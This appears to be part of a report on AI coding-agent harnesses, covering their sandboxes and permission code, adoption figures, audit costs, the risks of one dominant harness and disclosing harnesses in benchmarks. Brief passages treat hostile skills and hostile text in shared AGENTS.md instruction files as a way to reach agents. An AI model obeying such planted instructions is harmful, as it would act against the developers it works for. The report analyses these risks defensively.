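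Five of the eleven had no built-in sandbox: Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw. The April edition had suggested that large harnesses tend to have one, because the two largest did. The July edition added Hermes and OpenCode, which are about as large, and the pattern no longer held. Hermes can run commands in a container or on a remote machine, but it doesn't isolate commands that run directly on the user's computer.

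The code also reveals permission details that users would struggle to discover. When an OpenCode user chooses "always allow", a table of about 130 commands, written by a language model, determines how much that approval covers. For example, approving one `git commit` allows later commits but not every `git` command. Hermes blocks twelve kinds of destructive command even when the user has turned approvals off. It reads the approval setting only once, at startup, so a malicious skill can't switch approvals off later.

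Public code also makes a study's mistakes easier to correct. The April edition named the wrong language for Codex's command rules, and the July edition corrected it. Anyone could check the change against Codex's repository, but checking a claim about Claude Code requires a copy of the exposed source.

OpenAI published the code of Codex's command-line program in April 2025, according to 字母榜, so a vendor can sell flat-rate access to its harness and still let outsiders read it. Codex grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million between April and July. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, one person would need 2,800 hours to read it all, and reading the code as it was added over those three months would take more than two people working full time. An auditor would more likely start with the sandbox and permission code. By contrast, mini-SWE-agent's core is about 100 lines long.

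A vendor can also stop publishing its harness code. Google developed Gemini CLI in the open, but its successor, Antigravity CLI, is closed source. Google ended Gemini CLI service for consumer plans on June 18.

### Which harnesses do people use?

The best survey is JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which polled more than 15,000 professional developers from May to July. It found that 39% used Claude Code at work, 21% GitHub Copilot, 16% Codex, 12% Cursor and 7% OpenCode. Developers could name several tools, so these figures aren't market shares. Claude Code was the main tool for 31%. JetBrains sells coding software, including its own agents, but it adjusted the results for respondents' familiarity with its products.

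Other measures give very different results.

| Measure in 2026 | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains: developers using it at work, May–July | 39% | 16% | 7% | Covers only professional developers |
| Amplifying: attributed public work on GitHub, to November 30 | 83% | About 2% | Not given | Favors tools that sign their work |
| LangPop: signed public commits, July | 9.4 million | 14,000 | Not given | Misses unsigned work |
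| Amplifying: weekly npm downloads, average for four weeks to October 19 | 9 million | 16.7 million | 2.8 million | Counts installations, not people |
| opcldatabase: tokens used by coding apps on OpenRouter, April 28 | 10.3% | Not in top ten | Not in top ten | Leaves out subscription use |

The GitHub figures come from Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), which counted 225.8 million commits and pull requests (proposed sets of changes). Claude Code signs its commits by default, but Codex doesn't sign them, so the only Codex activity Amplifying could count was pull requests from Codex's cloud service. Codex leads Claude Code by 5.1 million to 4.2 million in pull requests opened by agents. Some of the signals used to identify agents also seem to have broken, as Amplifying recorded only nine pull requests in a week from Google's Jules agent, down almost 100% in four weeks.

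Codex barely appears in counts that rely only on signed commits, such as LangPop's *The AI coding tool index*. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), an academic census of 180 million code repositories, attributed 50% of identified AI commits to Claude Code and fewer than 1,000 commits to Codex. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found strong signs that its own methods missed some AI-assisted work.

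OpenRouter has the opposite bias. It sells access to many companies' models and ranks the applications that agree to tracking. Its customers pay by the token, so the ranking leaves out Claude Code and Codex usage on flat plans. On one OpenRouter page from early 2026, OpenClaw had used 13.7 trillion tokens and Claude Code 1.57 trillion.

The survey is probably the best guide to how many people use each harness, because it doesn't depend on signatures or on how people pay, but it can't show how much work they do in each one.

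### Did the rule changes move users?

Public data can't isolate the effect of price on independent harnesses. After Anthropic's April 4 rule, OpenClaw lost its lead on OpenRouter. On May 10, Hermes used 224 billion tokens there and OpenClaw 186 billion, according to RoboRhythms' *Hermes Agent Just Took OpenClaw’s OpenRouter Top Spot* (2026). But Hermes is also independent, so the rule applied to both, although Anthropic enforced it against OpenClaw first. Amplifying's *OpenClaw Foundation* links OpenClaw's decline to the rise of Hermes and doesn't mention the rule.

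The rule could even have increased traffic on OpenRouter, because a subscriber who lost the flat price might have started buying tokens there. opcldatabase (2026), a website that records OpenRouter's rankings, took its first snapshot on April 28, so it has no earlier figures for comparison. The older OpenRouter numbers can't substitute for them because they are inconsistent with later ones. RoboRhythms gives OpenClaw's all-time total in May as 9.17 trillion tokens, less than the total on OpenRouter's earlier page.

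In the JetBrains survey, which spans the April change, the share of developers using Claude Code rose from 18% to 39% between January and May–July, while Cursor's share fell from 18% to 12%. That fits the idea that Anthropic's discount attracted users. However, Codex grew from 3% to 16% while OpenAI was letting subscribers use their plans in outside harnesses, so a vendor's harness can grow quickly without an exclusive discount.

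Judging by downloads, independent harnesses seem to have grown faster around OpenAI's September 29 partner announcement. An undated snapshot in Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index*, probably from late August, shows 1.1 million weekly downloads for Pi and 1.5 million for OpenCode. Amplifying's weekly averages for the four weeks to October 19 were 4 million for Pi and 2.8 million for OpenCode. Claude Code's downloads rose by only about 10%, though many of its users now install it another way.

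Pi and OpenCode accepted ChatGPT logins before September, and Anthropic introduced its API credits during the same four weeks. Automated systems can also distort the counts. Amplifying's *npm downloads* describes a week in May when daily Codex installations jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million, then fell back.

A better test would compare Claude and GPT usage within OpenCode before and after April 4. Anthropic's rule raised the price of using Claude there but not GPT, so a fall in Claude's share would be clearer evidence that price affected usage. New model releases could still affect the result.

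### What an audit costs

Testing one harness with one model could cost several hundred dollars, and a broad audit could cost tens of thousands. Feng and colleagues' V3AST-Bench runs 424 tasks four times each, for a total of 1,696 runs per combination of harness and model. The table uses a price of about $0.40 per attempt, which is what Liu and Han paid for Claude Opus 5.5 on hard bug fixes.

| Audit with Claude Opus 5.5 | Runs | Cost at API prices |
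|---|---|---|
| One harness, once | 1,696 | $678 |
| Ten harnesses, once | 16,960 | $6,784 |
| Ten harnesses, every month for a year | 203,520 | $81,408 |

These figures leave out the cost of staff and computers. Longer tasks would also cost more. If each task cost $4 to $5, as Botfarm's coding jobs typically do, testing one harness would cost at least as much as testing ten does in the table.

Using fewer tasks saves money but makes differences harder to detect. Liu and Han calculate that a study with 45 tasks would detect a gap of a dozen percentage points between two harnesses only about half the time. A study with 445 tasks would detect a 5-point gap four times in five.

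Subscriptions make some harnesses cheaper to study than others. If Anthropic allowed the test, an auditor could run all 1,696 attempts in Claude Code on a $100 Max plan, since Botfarm's measurements imply that the plan covers about $2,250 of usage a month. Repeating the test in OpenCode would cost $678 at API prices, or $578 after the plan's API credit. The auditor would also pay API prices in Pi, even with a Claude login. With OpenAI's models, the auditor could use one ChatGPT plan in Codex, OpenCode and Pi.

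Researchers with little money therefore have a reason to test Claude only in Claude Code, the harness whose code they can't read. Anthropic and OpenAI have both run programs that give researchers free API credits. OpenAI's program offered up to $1,000, enough to test one harness and about half of another at these prices. Auditors can also run open models on their own computers, as Liu and Han did with two Qwen models, but the results may not apply to Claude or GPT.

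### Is it safer to have many harnesses?

When one harness dominates, a single flaw can affect a large share of agent work. On one day in late November, 17.5% of new public pull requests on GitHub carried Claude Code's marker, according to Amplifying. Spreading users across more harnesses would limit the reach of each flaw, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the total harm.

Suppose a million developers use agents, and every harness has a 10% chance each year of a flaw that exposes all its users. The expected number of people exposed is 100,000 a year, whether everyone uses one harness or they divide evenly among ten. But one harness creates a 10% chance of exposing everyone at once, while ten create a 65% chance of at least one smaller incident. If the ten were small projects that took less care, and each had a 20% chance of a flaw, the expected number would double to 200,000.

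Diversity among harnesses is most valuable when a very large incident does disproportionate damage, for example by overwhelming the people who have to repair it. Its value also depends on the harnesses failing independently, but they share code and methods, so their failures are not entirely independent. Four of the eleven in Barbaste and colleagues' study can use Bubblewrap, a Linux program that isolates commands. Codex includes its own copy, so updating the version that comes with Linux wouldn't necessarily fix the same flaw in that copy. Qwen Code began as a copy of Gemini CLI, and comments in Hermes's code credit OpenCode for the method Hermes uses to match edits.

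Instruction files are another weak point that harnesses share. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined 22,854 popular repositories and found that 26.3% had a main AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file. Since May, 17.1% of new adopters had started with CLAUDE.md, down from 73.7% in the first eight months of 2025. As more projects adopt AGENTS.md, the vendor-neutral format, hostile text in one file could reach every harness that reads it.

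Small projects may also lose their maintainers, and popularity is a poor guide to which ones will. OSS Insight's *The Coding Agent Wars* (2026) listed Aider in March with more than 42,000 GitHub stars and 180 contributors. Its last stable release had come out in February, and by July Barbaste and colleagues described it as in community maintenance. A few well-maintained harnesses with different sandbox and permission code would probably offer more protection than dozens of neglected copies. A foundation can help a project outlast its original company. Block, a payments company, gave its Goose harness to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in April.

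### Should every evaluation name its harness?

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score for a long agent task is incomplete unless the harness is disclosed. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the same standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points, which is almost twice the gap between the best and worst of the six models.

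The paper divides the variation in scores into three parts:

*V*<sub>total</sub> = *V*<sub>model</sub> + *V*<sub>harness</sub> + *V*<sub>interaction</sub>

The first part is how much models differ when their scores are averaged across harnesses, and the second is how much harnesses differ when scores are averaged across models. The third part, the interaction, is how much more a harness helps some models than others. Testing every model in one harness gives a fair ranking for that harness only. To estimate all three parts, researchers have to test several models in several harnesses.

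Zhang, Xu and colleagues also make the stronger claim that harnesses often matter more than models, but the evidence for it is weaker. They limit the claim to models of similar ability, which keeps the differences between models small. Liu and Han point out that most harness comparisons rely on single runs, although ten repeats of one unchanged setup have differed by as much as 6 points. They also cite a benchmark on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed.

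But the case for disclosure requires only that the harness can sometimes change a result a great deal, as it did in Feng and colleagues' safety tests. Even the connection between a harness and a benchmark can matter. In a study that Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

Besides the version and permission settings, a useful disclosure would describe how the harness was connected to the test and give the results of repeated runs. Vats and Golev also recommend reporting token use and waiting time, since two harnesses with similar scores can differ in both. A vendor can disclose all of this without publishing its code, but readers can use a version number to find the code that produced a score only if the harness is open. They can run the version of Claude Code that was tested, but they can't read its code.
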